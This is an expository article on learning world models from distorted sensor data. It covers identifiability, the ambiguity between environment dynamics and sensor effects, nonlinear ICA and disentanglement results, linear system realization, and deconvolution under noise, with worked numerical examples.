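# Learning world models from distorted sensor data: separating environment from perception

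## The learner, the sensor and the world behind it

A world model is a learned model that predicts future sensor readings or future internal states, often separately for each action the learner could take. Engineers build such models so that a robot or program can compare the consequences of several actions before taking one. The training data is nearly always indirect evidence about the environment. Lenses, chips, cables and dust can affect the camera images, joint angles and microphone signals that a robot receives. A learner that starts without a description of its own sensors has to use the same readings to work out both what the environment is doing and how the sensors alter the data.

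In a few settings, a program has direct access to the true state of its environment. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives chess and Go as examples and contrasts them with a real robot, which relies on noisy sensors. The robot has to act on a *belief state*, an internal estimate of the true state. An encoder, which is a learned function from sensor readings to internal states, produces this estimate.

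*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) notes that some researchers reserve the term "world model" for an explicit model of how the environment changes, which can be run forward step by step, while others use it for any predictive regularity inside a large network, even if the network has no separable part for the environment's dynamics. The explicit sense matters more here because one can ask which parts of an explicit model represent the world and which represent the sensor.

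### Two equations

The *environment* is whatever lies beyond the sensors and produces their readings. At any moment it is in some condition, the *hidden state*, written z. For a cart on a rail, z is the cart's position and velocity. For a kitchen, z covers the place of every cup and a great deal else. The learner never reads z directly. It takes an *action* a, such as a push to the left, and the environment moves to a new hidden state z′:

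z′ ~ T(z, a)

In words: chance draws the next hidden state from a distribution that depends on the present hidden state and the action. T is the *transition law*. (A deterministic environment is the special case in which T puts all the probability on one outcome.) What the learner does receive is a *reading* x:

x = g(z)

Here g is the *sensor function*, the rule that turns a hidden state z into a reading x. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) suggests thinking of g as the process that renders a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) follows control theory and represents a noisy sensor by giving g a second input, a random disturbance v, so that x = g(z, v).

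The notation assumes that T depends only on the present state and action, so z must contain everything about the present that affects the future. The cart's velocity therefore belongs in z, although no single sharp photograph shows it. The notation also assumes that T and g stay constant over time. Zhu explicitly makes this assumption about each environment, but real sensors sometimes violate it.

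For a learner that already has T and g, estimating the hidden state is an old and well-understood problem, which engineers call filtering. The learner keeps a probability for every candidate z. When it acts, it pushes these probabilities forward through T, which gives a forecast. When the next reading arrives, it multiplies the forecast probability of each candidate by the probability of that reading under that candidate, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

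new belief in z ∝ p(x | z) × forecast for z

The forecast uses only the transition law, and the correction uses only the sensor function. A learner that knows one of them can therefore use it to help estimate the other. With direct access to the states, for example, it could fit a linear T by ordinary regression. The problem is harder when the learner knows neither, because it must use the same readings to learn both a model of how the environment changes and a *perception model*, which describes how readings arise from the environment.

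### Four kinds of distortion

*Distortion* here means any way in which readings differ from the hidden state. It covers quite different problems that need different solutions.

A fisheye lens produces a *reversible warp*. In a picture of a flat wall, the straight edges of the door come out curved, but every visible point of the wall still lands on its own spot, so anyone with the formula for the lens can straighten the image. Mathematically, g is invertible, which means that different hidden states always give different readings. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) assume an invertible g to study this kind of distortion by itself. Their learner must undo an unknown nonlinear change of coordinates, but every reading still contains the full state.

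A car's blind spot is a case of *lost information*. The mirror shows the same picture whether or not there is a motorcycle beside the rear door, so no formula applied to that picture can determine whether one is there. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) illustrates this with squaring, which sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so an output of 1 doesn't determine the input. It makes the same point about video, where different physical changes can produce the same change on the screen. Earlier observations sometimes supply the missing information. The driver may have seen the motorcycle in the mirror two seconds ago, and a velocity that is missing from one frame can often be worked out from two.

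*Noise* is the familiar kind of distortion. A bathroom scale shows 70.2, 70.6 and 70.1 kilograms for the same person within a minute. Averaging the readings helps if the errors are independent and the state, here the person's weight, stays constant. If the state is also changing, the learner has to decide how much of the variation to attribute to it, which requires an assumption about T.

A sensor can also *drift or fail*. A thermometer may read a tenth of a degree higher each month as it ages, or a camera may lose a row of pixels. Both violate the assumption that g is constant. Slow drift in a sensor can look exactly like a slow change in the world. For example, a rising temperature record could come from an ageing thermometer or a warming room.

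Real devices combine all of these. A car's reversing camera bends the picture, misses what is behind the bumper, produces grainy images at dusk and collects mud.

### Does the regularity belong to the world or to the sensor?

Suppose a cart rolls at a steady speed past a camera whose lens compresses the edges of the picture. In the image, the cart covers 40 pixels a second in the middle and 20 near the edge. A learner that has only the images can explain this by a lens that compresses the edges, or by an undistorted lens and a cart that slows down towards the ends of its rail. Both explanations fit every frame and predict the same images as long as the camera stays where it is, so more footage of the same kind can't show whether the slowdown belongs to the sensor g or the dynamics T. Turning the camera a little would distinguish the two explanations, because the slow region would move along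 the rail with the camera if the lens were responsible, but stay at the ends of the rail if the cart were. The problem is to find out when the data and explicit assumptions are enough to separate environment from perception, when they aren't, and what additional structure or action would make them enough.

### Recovery up to what?

The technical word for "settled" is *identifiable*. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, define a strict version and a usable one. For a class of candidate world models, let P(W) be the distribution of data that candidate W would produce. The class is strongly identifiable if different candidates always produce different distributions, so that P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ = W₂.

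Almost nothing worth modelling meets this standard. Kori and Russo explain why with the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first memory slot and the blue block in its second, while another stores them the other way round. If the second model also swaps the slots that each action affects, the two can make all the same predictions and decisions. They are mathematically unequal, but the difference doesn't matter. The usable definition therefore requires only that P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ ~ W₂, where "~" means that the models differ only in declared ways that don't change their meaning.

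Much of what an identifiability claim means depends on that declared set. Exchanging the slots is a *relabelling*, a one-to-one renaming of hidden states, with the laws and the sensor function adjusted so that every prediction stays the same. Changing units is another example. A model in feet and a model in metres can describe the same room, and Celsius differs from Fahrenheit by a scale factor and a shifted zero. Rotation is a less obvious example. If the hidden states form a perfectly round cloud of points, as in a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with equal spread in all directions, the cloud looks the same after any rotation, so its shape doesn't indicate where the axes should go. For this reason, Klindt and colleagues call perfect recovery "too much to hope for" and aim for an internal state of the form Qz, where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection.

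Whether a leftover rotation is harmless depends on how the model is used. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If c is the cup's position and k is the knife's, the model might have learned the rotated variables u = (c + k)/√2 and w = (c − k)/√2. No information is missing, since c = (u + w)/√2 and k = (u − w)/√2. But a controller that treats u as the cup's position and raises it by one unit, with w fixed, moves both the cup and the knife by about 0.7.

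The rotated model made no false prediction in this story. Someone who uses u and w together gets everything right, and the accident comes from reading one coordinate as one object. The ambiguity between the cart and the lens is worse than a difference in naming, because a learner that picks the wrong account will mispredict what happens when the camera turns.

Klindt and colleagues describe identifiability as depending not on the data alone but on both the world and the learner, meaning what one assumes about the process that generates the data and what the training procedure rewards. Changing either can alter what is recoverable.

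### Three levels of success

Saying that a model "has learned the world" can mean at least three things: it predicts sensor readings well, it has recovered the hidden states up to a stated ambiguity, or it has recovered how those states respond to actions, including actions that were rare in the training data.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn the last two into conditions that one can check when the environment is deterministic, so that z′ = f(z, a) for some function f. Let r be the map from the true hidden state to the model's internal state, by way of the sensor and the encoder. Recovering the states requires r to be one-to-one, so that distinct hidden states never share an internal state. Recovering the response to actions requires, for every state and every action,

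f̂(r(z), a) = r(f(z, a))

where f̂ is the learned dynamics. Acting in the world and then encoding the result must lead to the same internal state as encoding first and then applying the learned dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model that meets both conditions *faithful*.

Either condition can hold without the other. An encoder that maps every reading to the same internal point satisfies the equation trivially but recovers nothing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed the opposite failure in CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's transitions. A decoder could still read the state perfectly from the representation at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell as its predictions got worse. When they kept the transitions exact and corrupted the encoder instead,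 reward could stay high even though multi-step predictions failed. High reward is therefore weak evidence that either condition holds.

What a model can learn about the effects of actions depends on the *behaviour policy*, the rule that chose the actions during data collection. Zhang and colleagues observe that a predictor that ignores actions captures only the average change under that policy. Adding the action as an input helps only to the extent that actions varied in similar states. If every driver in the recordings brakes at red lights, the recordings contain very little information about what happens when a driver does not. Predicting the result of an action other than the one usually taken in a state is called *counterfactual prediction*, and planning consists largely of such predictions.

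### How current models learn

One family of models predicts sensor readings. The network takes past video frames, and perhaps an action, and is trained to predict the next frame the camera recorded. The target is fixed data, and people can look at the output and see what went wrong. Klindt and colleagues report the usual argument for the alternative, which is that pixel-perfect prediction wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. A driving model, for example, has little use for the exact movement of each leaf beside the road.

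The alternative is to predict in an internal representation. Its best-known form is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the recent lists, and in some versions an action, to predict the next one. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the actual next image. *JEPA-x* (2026) gives the training objective of one such system, LeWorldModel, as the squared distance between the predicted list and the encoder's output, plus a weighted regularizer.

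The regularizer is needed because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and the target. As Zhu points out, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input makes prediction perfect but useless, a failure known as collapse. LeWorldModel and the related LeJEPA prevent this by pushing the encoder's outputs over many images towards the round Gaussian cloud described above, which keeps them from all landing on a single point. Other systems use different safeguards. Dreamer, for instance, also has to reconstruct the image from the internal states it predicts. A pure JEPA skips this reconstruction, so, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes, it produces no picture that a person or an ordinary program could inspect.

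Nothing in this design guarantees that the encoder undoes g and the predictor stands in for T. Zhu warns against confusing the internal state with the hidden state, since the two need not correspond one to one. A pure JEPA also has no perception model in the strict sense, because no part of it goes from states back to readings. And training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together, so either can compensate for the other. In the cart example, an encoder that straightens the picture can go with a predictor of steady motion, and an encoder that leaves the picture bent can go with one that predicts the cart slowing near the edges. Both pairs can forecast the next internal state without error. The regularizer may favour one pair, but it does so based on how the internal states are distributed. Whether the favoured pair matches the real lens therefore depends on how the real hidden states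 are distributed.

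## Why perfect prediction does not single out one world

The encoder and predictor of a JEPA can compensate for each other, and so can the transition law and sensor function of any world model. Even with unlimited data, a learner that predicted every reading as accurately as chance allows, whatever action it took, might not have found the true environment and sensor. One can always build other pairs of transition law and sensor function that predict exactly as well.

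### Renaming the hidden states

Start with a world that has a transition law T, a sensor function g and some distribution for its first hidden state z₀. Let φ be any one-to-one map that gives each hidden state z a new name w = φ(z), and let φ⁻¹ turn the new names back into the old ones. Now build a second world whose states are the w's:

- For the first state, draw z₀ as before and set w₀ = φ(z₀).
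- To move on from w under action a, compute z = φ⁻¹(w), draw z′ from T(z, a) and set w′ = φ(z′).
- For the sensor function, use g̃(w) = g(φ⁻¹(w)).

When the two worlds run with the same actions and the same chance draws, their states satisfy w = φ(z) at every step, by induction. This is true at the start, because w₀ = φ(z₀). If it is true at one step, the second world's rule recovers z from w, draws the same z′ and sets w′ = φ(z′), so it is also true at the next step. The second world's reading is therefore always g̃(w) = g(φ⁻¹(φ(z))) = g(z), which is the first world's reading.

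Choosing actions based on earlier readings doesn't help a learner tell the two worlds apart, because it gets the same readings in both and so makes the same choices. The worlds remain indistinguishable with sensor noise, if both receive the same random disturbance. The proof doesn't require the map φ to be smooth, so φ may send neighbouring states to distant ones.

The same problem arises in work on current robot models. *CausalWAM* (2026) deals with models that learn from recordings of observations and actions, and acknowledges that matching those recordings perfectly determines neither the full hidden state nor a unique encoder. It therefore aims to recover only the variables that drive the actions, as one block separate from the nuisance variables and known up to an invertible transformation.

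The proof relies on being free to change T and g together. If the learner already knows g, and g is invertible, then g(φ⁻¹(w)) = g(w) implies φ⁻¹(w) = w, so the states cannot be renamed. If it knows T instead, the states can still be renamed by any symmetry of T, such as moving the zero mark along a long uniform rail.

When a known sensor loses information, more worlds fit its data equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives about 69% heads, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, so no number of tosses can determine μ and σ separately.

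### A sensor that squares

When g is invertible, the states can be renamed using g itself. Setting w = g(z) makes the new sensor function g̃(w) = w, which is a perfect sensor. Every world with an invertible warp therefore has an equivalent world with no warp, in which the readings are the states.

Suppose World A has a hidden state z that is uniform between 0 and 1, and a sensor that reports z². World B has a state w with density 1/(2√w) on the same interval, which is highest near zero, and a sensor that reports w exactly. In A, a reading falls below 0.25 when z is below 0.5, which happens half the time. In B, the area under the density from 0 to 0.25 is √0.25, which is also one half. In both worlds, the probability of a reading below any threshold c between 0 and 1 is √c, so a passive learner that looks at one reading at a time will find no difference between them.

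Now let the learner push. In A, a push adds 0.1 to z wherever there is room to move. From z = 0.2 the state goes to 0.3 and the reading rises from 0.04 to 0.09. From z = 0.8 the state goes to 0.9 and the reading rises from 0.64 to 0.81. A believer in B has to accept that the same push moves the state more than three times as far in one place as in the other. The law that does this is

w′ = (√w + 0.1)² = w + 0.2√w + 0.01

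and it gives 0.09 from 0.04 and 0.81 from 0.64, as it should. B still fits.

The readings from the pushes don't rule out B, though most people will feel that they do. In A, a push does the same thing everywhere and the curve in the sensor accounts for the rest, whereas in B the law of motion happens to have the same effect on the readings as a squaring sensor. Rejecting B for this reason relies on a preference for uniform laws, a form of the preference for simplicity, which doesn't come from the readings. Some real laws do depend on position. On a rail that gets smoother towards one end, for example, the same push moves a cart further near that end.

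Even the preference for uniform laws may not be enough. Consider a World C, with the state

w = z + 0.01 sin(20πz)

This map is one-to-one because w always increases with z. Each time z grows by 0.1, the sine completes a full cycle, so w also grows by 0.1. A push of 0.1 is therefore as uniform in C as in A, even though C has a ripple in its states and a matching ripple in its sensor. If the learner can push by any amount, and requires each size of push to have the same effect everywhere, it can rule out C, and the only remaining ambiguity is in the zero point, scale and direction. Assuming uniformity therefore narrows the possibilities this much only when the actions are varied enough.

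### Fixing the distribution of the hidden states

One might also object to B's lopsided density. The learner could require the hidden state to be uniform between 0 and 1. With a single coordinate this works well, since the only continuous one-to-one maps that keep a uniform distribution uniform are the one that changes nothing and the flip from z to 1 − z. With two or more coordinates it fails, and several of the best-known results in the field concern this case.

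The oldest version of this problem comes from factor analysis, where statisticians explain many measurements as weighted sums of a few hidden Gaussian factors. Rotating the factors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the data can't determine the weights. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a rough counting argument. Means and covariances completely describe a Gaussian distribution, and n measurements have only about n²/2 distinct covariances to determine the n² unknown weights.

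*Independent component analysis* (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the hidden sources are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two microphones in a room might each record a mixture of two people's voices. A sum of independent signals tends to be closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the microphone signals are the separate voices. The basic theorem assumes linear, invertible, noise-free mixing and as many sensors as sources. ICA cannot determine the volume, sign or order of the voices, but these rarely matter.

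Real sensors distort signals nonlinearly as well as adding them together, so the next step is to allow a nonlinear mixing function. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; longer version 1999) showed that the guarantee then fails, because an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many solutions. These solutions differ in nontrivial ways, whereas the linear case leaves only volume and order undetermined.

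We can illustrate the construction with two readings, the height and weight of a large number of people. We can replace each person's weight with a percentile, the share of people of the same height who weigh less. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine weight, so they qualify as two independent sources that generate the data. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight qualify equally well. Because the construction can make any reading a "source", independence alone cannot tell us what lies behind the sensors.

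Assuming only that the sources are independent, the mixing function is smooth and invertible, and the samples are independent of one another, the sources remain undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the last assumption is the one worth dropping, because samples that arrive in a sequence can carry enough extra information to recover the sources.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought the problem to deep learning. Many researchers at the time hoped that a network shown only images would find a *disentangled* representation, where each coordinate follows a single factor such as size or brightness. The paper proves that for two or more independent hidden factors with any probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the joint distribution unchanged but mix the factors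 so thoroughly that changing any one old coordinate changes all the new ones.

One such map converts each factor to its percentile, then to the matching point on a bell curve. The factors now form a round cloud, which the map rotates by 45 degrees before undoing the conversions. For example, an object with brightness at the 84th percentile and median size has bell-curve values of 1 for brightness and 0 for size. The rotation turns (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71), which puts both new coordinates at the 76th percentile, so making the object brighter has changed both.

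A network that learns the original factors and one that learns the rotated factors can therefore generate the same distribution of images. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is entangled with respect to the other, and the images provide no evidence for choosing between them. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that the learner sees only images, without labels, actions or order in time.

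Locatello and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, six regularization strengths and fifty random seeds on each of seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The seed and the regularization strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without the true labels, they could not reliably pick out the good models, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set. The study covers only methods from 2018 and images in no particular order, but its results are what we would expect if the training objective doesn't distinguish between the candidates.

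The theorem covers arbitrary data sets, but real data has structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution because this structure favours it. For that to happen, the model must be biased towards a particular set of solutions, and the data must come from a world where those solutions are correct.

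### What linearity leaves open

Engineers who identify machines from records of inputs and outputs have lived with this ambiguity since the 1960s. They have a much tidier version of it, because they usually assume that everything is linear:

z′ = Mz + Pa, x = Sz

Here M describes how the state changes by itself, P how actions change it, and S how the sensor reads it. The model can also include a term for an action's immediate effect on the reading. For any invertible matrix R, we can describe the state z by new coordinates w, with z = Rw. Replacing M by R⁻¹MR, P by R⁻¹P and S by SR gives a different model with the same readings for every sequence of actions. This is the relabelling proof again, with φ restricted to matrices.

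A cart shows how different the two descriptions can look. Let its state be its position p and velocity v, with p′ = p + v and v′ = v + a, where a is the push applied at each step, and let the sensor report p. The same cart can be described by p and q, where q = p + v is its position one step later. Its laws are then p′ = q and q′ = 2q − p + a, with no velocity variable. If the cart starts at p = 0 with v = 1, so that q = 1, and receives a single push of 1 in the first step, both models put it at position 1 and then at position 3.

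*Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) surveys results on linear models that reproduce a system's complete response. The models with the fewest state variables are called *minimal*. Any two minimal models are related by exactly one invertible matrix R, so they differ only in their choice of coordinates. This holds when the system is linear, doesn't change over time and has finitely many state variables, and when the response is free of noise and starts from rest. Van Overschee and De Moor define the task as finding the matrices from the inputs and outputs up to a change of coordinates. One can also fix the coordinates by convention, using a canonical form, but according to *Parametrizations of Linear Dynamical Systems* this may cause numerical difficulties.

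A minimal model can, however, leave out parts of the real machine. A theorem by Rudolf Kalman states that a linear model is minimal exactly when it is *controllable* and *observable*. Controllable means that some sequence of actions can steer the system from any state to any other. Observable means that the readings, together with the known actions, determine the state at the start. As De Schutter notes, the record of inputs and outputs reveals only the part of a system that has both properties. The real machine may have other parts, and those can even be unstable. Suppose a pump has a bearing that gets a little hotter every hour, and none of the gauges respond to its temperature. The readings show no sign of the problem until the bearing seizes and the pump stops, so a minimal model of the earlier record leaves the bearing out.

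### States that no experiment can tell apart

The bearing's temperature introduces an ambiguity that renaming doesn't cover. Two hidden states are *indistinguishable* if, starting from either one, every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities for every sequence of readings. A model may merge indistinguishable states, or split one state into many indistinguishable ones, and the learner will never detect the difference.

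*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far such merging can go. The practical aim is to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and a simulation takes less computation if it leaves out whatever the agent couldn't detect. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives its sensory signals from a computer and may be unable to discover this.

Rosas and colleagues begin with the *interface*, the full set of probabilities for sequences of readings given sequences of actions. It contains everything the learner could find out by acting and observing, and no hidden states. A *transducer* is a machine that generates an interface. It has a memory state, and for each memory state and action, it assigns a probability to every combination of reading and next memory state. The pair of T and g from the opening section is a special case. Every interface has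 at least one transducer, because a machine can always use the complete history of actions and readings as its memory. They compare this full-history transducer to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

Rosas and colleagues' main example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The cards can be in 13! (about 6.2 billion) orders, and a faithful simulation of the deck needs a state for each. The robot can move the front card to the back or shuffle the deck, and its camera sees only whether the top card is red or black. They point out that a memory that counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle is enough to predict what the camera sees, and it needs only roughly 13² states.

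The counts are enough for the first pass through the deck. After that, the same cards come round again in the same order, so a perfect predictor must also remember the order of the colours. This still takes fewer than 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states. The deck and this short memory generate the same interface, but Rosas and colleagues point out that one would describe the deck as a physical process "out there" and the memory as a record of what the robot knows.

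The standard way to shrink a transducer is *bisimulation*, which merges two states if, for every action, they give the same probability to each combination of a reading and the group of merged states that follows. This never alters the interface. Rosas and colleagues show that two worlds with the same interface can still differ by more than the names of their states, even after each has been merged as much as possible.

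Suppose that a lamp shows red or green with equal probability the first time anyone looks, and keeps that colour forever. One model has three states, "undecided", "red" and "green", and starts in "undecided". Another has only "red" and "green", and starts in one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss before the learner arrived. No observation of the lamp can distinguish the two models. Bisimulation can't reduce the first to the second, because it only merges states that make identical predictions. The predictions from "undecided" are exactly the average of those from "red" and "green", so they match neither. The models also describe different worlds, and no one-to-one renaming of states turns one into the other. In the first, the colour isn't decided until someone looks, whereas in the second it was already fixed but unseen.

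If we allow negative numbers in place of ordinary probabilities, we can always remove these mixtures and reach the fewest possible states. But nobody can run the resulting model as a sequence of events, because events can't have negative probabilities. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary transducer.

The predictions nevertheless determine a unique machine, the *ε-transducer*. Each of its memory states is a group of histories of actions and readings that lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. For the lamp it has three states: nothing seen yet, red seen, green seen. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states reduces any *predictive* model to the ε-transducer, up to a renaming of states. A model is predictive if its memory contains no information about future readings beyond what the past provides. The two-state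 lamp isn't predictive in this sense, since its first state already contains a colour that no reading has revealed. Two ideal learners could therefore believe in different worlds behind the same sensors and still agree completely on what the past tells them about the future.

### When the difference matters

A world model can be trusted despite many of these ambiguities, and Klindt and colleagues prove this for one important case. Suppose a model has recovered the hidden state up to a rotation, and the cost of a plan is the same in every rotated version of the world, as it is when the cost depends only on the distance from a fixed centre. Then planning in the model gives the same best plan and expected cost as planning with the true states. The theorem doesn't cover a cost that depends on one particular coordinate, such as the position of a cup, but one can still get the right plan by rotating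 the cost along with the states.

This suggests that an ambiguity between two models is harmless if one can translate between them for everything the learner will later do, including its goals and any new sensors. It becomes dangerous when the learner receives knowledge that hasn't been translated into its model. Suppose a technician replaces the sensor in the squared example and announces that the new one reports the true state. Where the old sensor read 0.04, a learner that believes in World A now expects 0.2, while one that believes in World B still expects 0.04, even though they agreed about every reading of the old sensor and every push. Merged states are riskier still, because a robot that has reduced its deck to a pattern of colours has no information about the numbers to translate when it gets a camera that can read them.

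The cart that seemed to slow down at the edges of the picture is a different case, because its two explanations, a bent lens and a slow stretch of rail, agree only while the camera stands still. They aren't relabellings of each other, since the slow stretch would have to move along the rail every time the camera turned to keep matching the effect of the lens.

Perfect prediction also leaves open the effects of actions that the behaviour policy never tried. Let z be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let the heater setting be a = −0.2z at every step. If the true law has the form z′ = mz + pa, the records show only the combination z′ = (m − 0.2p)z. Suppose the difference shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step. Then m = 0.9 with p = 1 fits the records, as do m = 0.7 with p = 0, where the heater does nothing, and m = 0.5 with p = −1, where heating cools the room.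 With the heater off, these models predict that the difference will shrink to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 of its value, respectively. Relabelling the temperatures cannot turn one model into another. Zhang and colleagues derive bounds for a more general linear setting with an invertible sensor, and find that when actions vary only slightly in similar states, a model can predict accurately under the behaviour policy and still make much larger errors about other actions.

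## What noisy and incomplete sensors hide

When a sensor loses information or adds noise, no formula can recover the hidden state from a single reading. A learner with many readings may still learn how the hidden states are distributed, meaning which ones are common and which features tend to occur together. For example, if everyone in a town steps once onto a noisy scale, the readings can show how weights vary without showing anybody's exact weight.

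The literature on this problem calls the clean quantity behind a reading the *signal*. In *Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems*, Tachella, Chen and Davies (2022) distinguish *signal recovery*, finding the signal behind each reading, from *model identification*, finding the set of signals that occur. They point out that either can succeed where the other fails.

### Two pixels, one visible at a time

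Suppose a display has two pixels, each on half the time, and a camera sees only one of them at any moment. The recordings look the same whether the two pixels always match or are independent, because each pixel is on in half of the frames that show it.

Many other worlds also fit the recordings. Let q be the probability that both pixels are on. Each pixel is on half the time, so both are off with probability q, and each of the two mixed cases has probability ½ − q. Any q from 0 to ½ fits. World A has q = ½, World B has q = ¼, and in a world with q = 0 the pixels are always opposite.

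World A has two possible states and World B has four, so no one-to-one relabeling of states can turn one into the other. A learner that sees the left pixel on can be certain that the right one is also on in World A, but in World B the probability is only one half. A few frames that show both pixels are enough to tell the worlds apart, because a single mismatch rules out World A, and ten matches in a row would happen in World B only once in 1,024 tries. A learner that can move its camera may be able to obtain such frames itself. A sensor that reports only how many pixels are on would also work, since in World A that number is never one.

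### How much of the variation is noise?

Suppose a sensor's reading is the signal plus independent noise, and the readings have mean zero and variance 4. The variances of signal and noise add, so they could be 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. If both are Gaussian, the readings have the same distribution in either case, so single readings cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, however many are collected.

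The split matters for estimating the signal. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, give a classical result, Tweedie's formula, for the best estimate of the signal from a reading y with Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

best estimate = y + σ² × (slope of log p(y))

Here p is the distribution of the readings, and "best" means the smallest average squared error. For a Gaussian with variance 4, the slope is −y/4. A reading of 2 therefore gives an estimate of 1.5 if the noise variance is 1, and 1 if it is 2. The learner can get p from its data, but it needs another source for σ².

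A second reading of the same signal with fresh noise would be enough. The noises are independent, so the covariance of the two readings is the variance of the signal, either 3 or 2. A method called Noise2Noise trains a network f to predict the second reading from the first. Tachella and Davies prove that

average of (f(y₁) − y₂)² = average of (f(y₁) − x)² + constant

where x is the signal. The network can't predict fresh noise, so it does best by predicting the signal. The proof assumes only that the two noises are independent and that the second averages zero, and researchers have used the method on electron micrographs of the same object. Successive readings can stand in for repeated ones if the signal changes more slowly than the noise.

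If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, we can split one reading y into two by drawing artificial noise ω with the same variance and setting y₁ = y + ω and y₂ = y − ω. The errors in y₁ and y₂ are then independent, so Noise2Noise applies. But the ambiguity remains, because the result depends on the noise variance we assume. If the readings have variance 4, the covariance of y₁ and y₂ is 4 minus the variance of ω, so we would infer a signal variance of 3 if we assumed a noise variance of 1, and 2 if we assumed 2.

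### Dividing out the noise

*Deconvolution* recovers the whole distribution of the signal, beyond its variance, from noisy readings. The tool is the *characteristic function*, φ(w) = average of e^{iwX}, which averages a wave of frequency w over all the values of a random quantity X. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are the same distribution. For independent quantities, the characteristic function of the sum is the product of the separate ones, so

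φ_signal(w) = φ_readings(w) / φ_noise(w)

A Gaussian with mean zero and variance v has the characteristic function φ(w) = e^{−vw²/2}. Dividing the function for variance 4 by the function for variance 1 gives the function for variance 3, as expected, because the variances of independent variables add. Tachella and colleagues use this division to show that known noise doesn't prevent identification if φ_noise is never zero.

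If φ_noise is zero at one isolated frequency, continuity determines the signal's characteristic function there. If it is zero over a whole band of frequencies, the readings contain no information about the signal in that band. For example, noise with density (1 − cos x)/(πx²) has φ_noise(w) = 1 − |w| for w between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Suppose one signal has that same density, and another is 0 half the time and otherwise an odd multiple of π, with probability 2/(π²k²) for each of kπ and −kπ. Their characteristic functions agree between −1 and 1 and differ only where the noise multiplies them by zero. The readings therefore have the same distribution, although the first signal takes a continuous range of values and the second takes only isolated ones.

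Tachella and Davies warn that learning the distribution of signals can be impossible even when learning to denoise them is possible, and these two signals are an example. If the reading is exactly π, the second signal must have been 0 or π, with equal probability, while the first could have been almost anything. The best estimate is π/2 in both cases, so the same denoiser is right for both.

With Gaussian noise, φ_noise is never zero, but it becomes very small at high frequencies. If the noise has variance 1, dividing by φ_noise multiplies any error in the measured φ_readings by about 90 at w = 3 and about 270,000 at w = 5. High frequencies describe the fine detail of a distribution, such as whether it has one peak or two close together. That detail is identifiable with infinite data, but may be impossible to recover from any data set that somebody could collect.

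### When nobody knows the noise

Repeated readings of the same thing can reveal the noise as well as the signal, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the signal. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the characteristic function of the difference is φ_noise(w)². *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution Interpreted as Blind Isotonic Regression* (2018) estimates the noise this way and then divides it out, adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. An older theorem by Kotlarski for repeated readings requires that the characteristic functions of both signal and noise are never zero. *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* (2024) drops this requirement for the noise but adds conditions on the signal.

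A more surprising theorem doesn't require repeated readings. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) considers a signal with two parts that depend on each other, each with its own independent noise. It assumes nothing else about the noise, but restricts how the two parts depend on each other and how often the signal takes extreme values. Under these conditions, the readings determine the distributions of both signal and noise, up to a shift, according to the summary in *Deconvolution of spherical data corrupted with unknown noise* (2022).

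The restriction on extreme values has to exclude Gaussian signals, because for them the data can't determine how much of the variance is noise. Suppose two channels each have variance 4 and their covariance is 1.5. Gaussian signals with variance 3 and correlation 0.5 fit if the noise has variance 1, but Gaussian signals with variance 2 and correlation 0.75 fit equally well if the noise has variance 2. We can learn least from the data when the signals are Gaussian, as with rotations in independent component analysis.

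The leftover shift is like the error in a scale that reads a kilogram too heavy. The scale gives the same numbers as an accurate one would in a town where everyone weighs a kilogram more. The error only relabels the weights, and it causes no trouble until someone compares the readings with those from a second scale.

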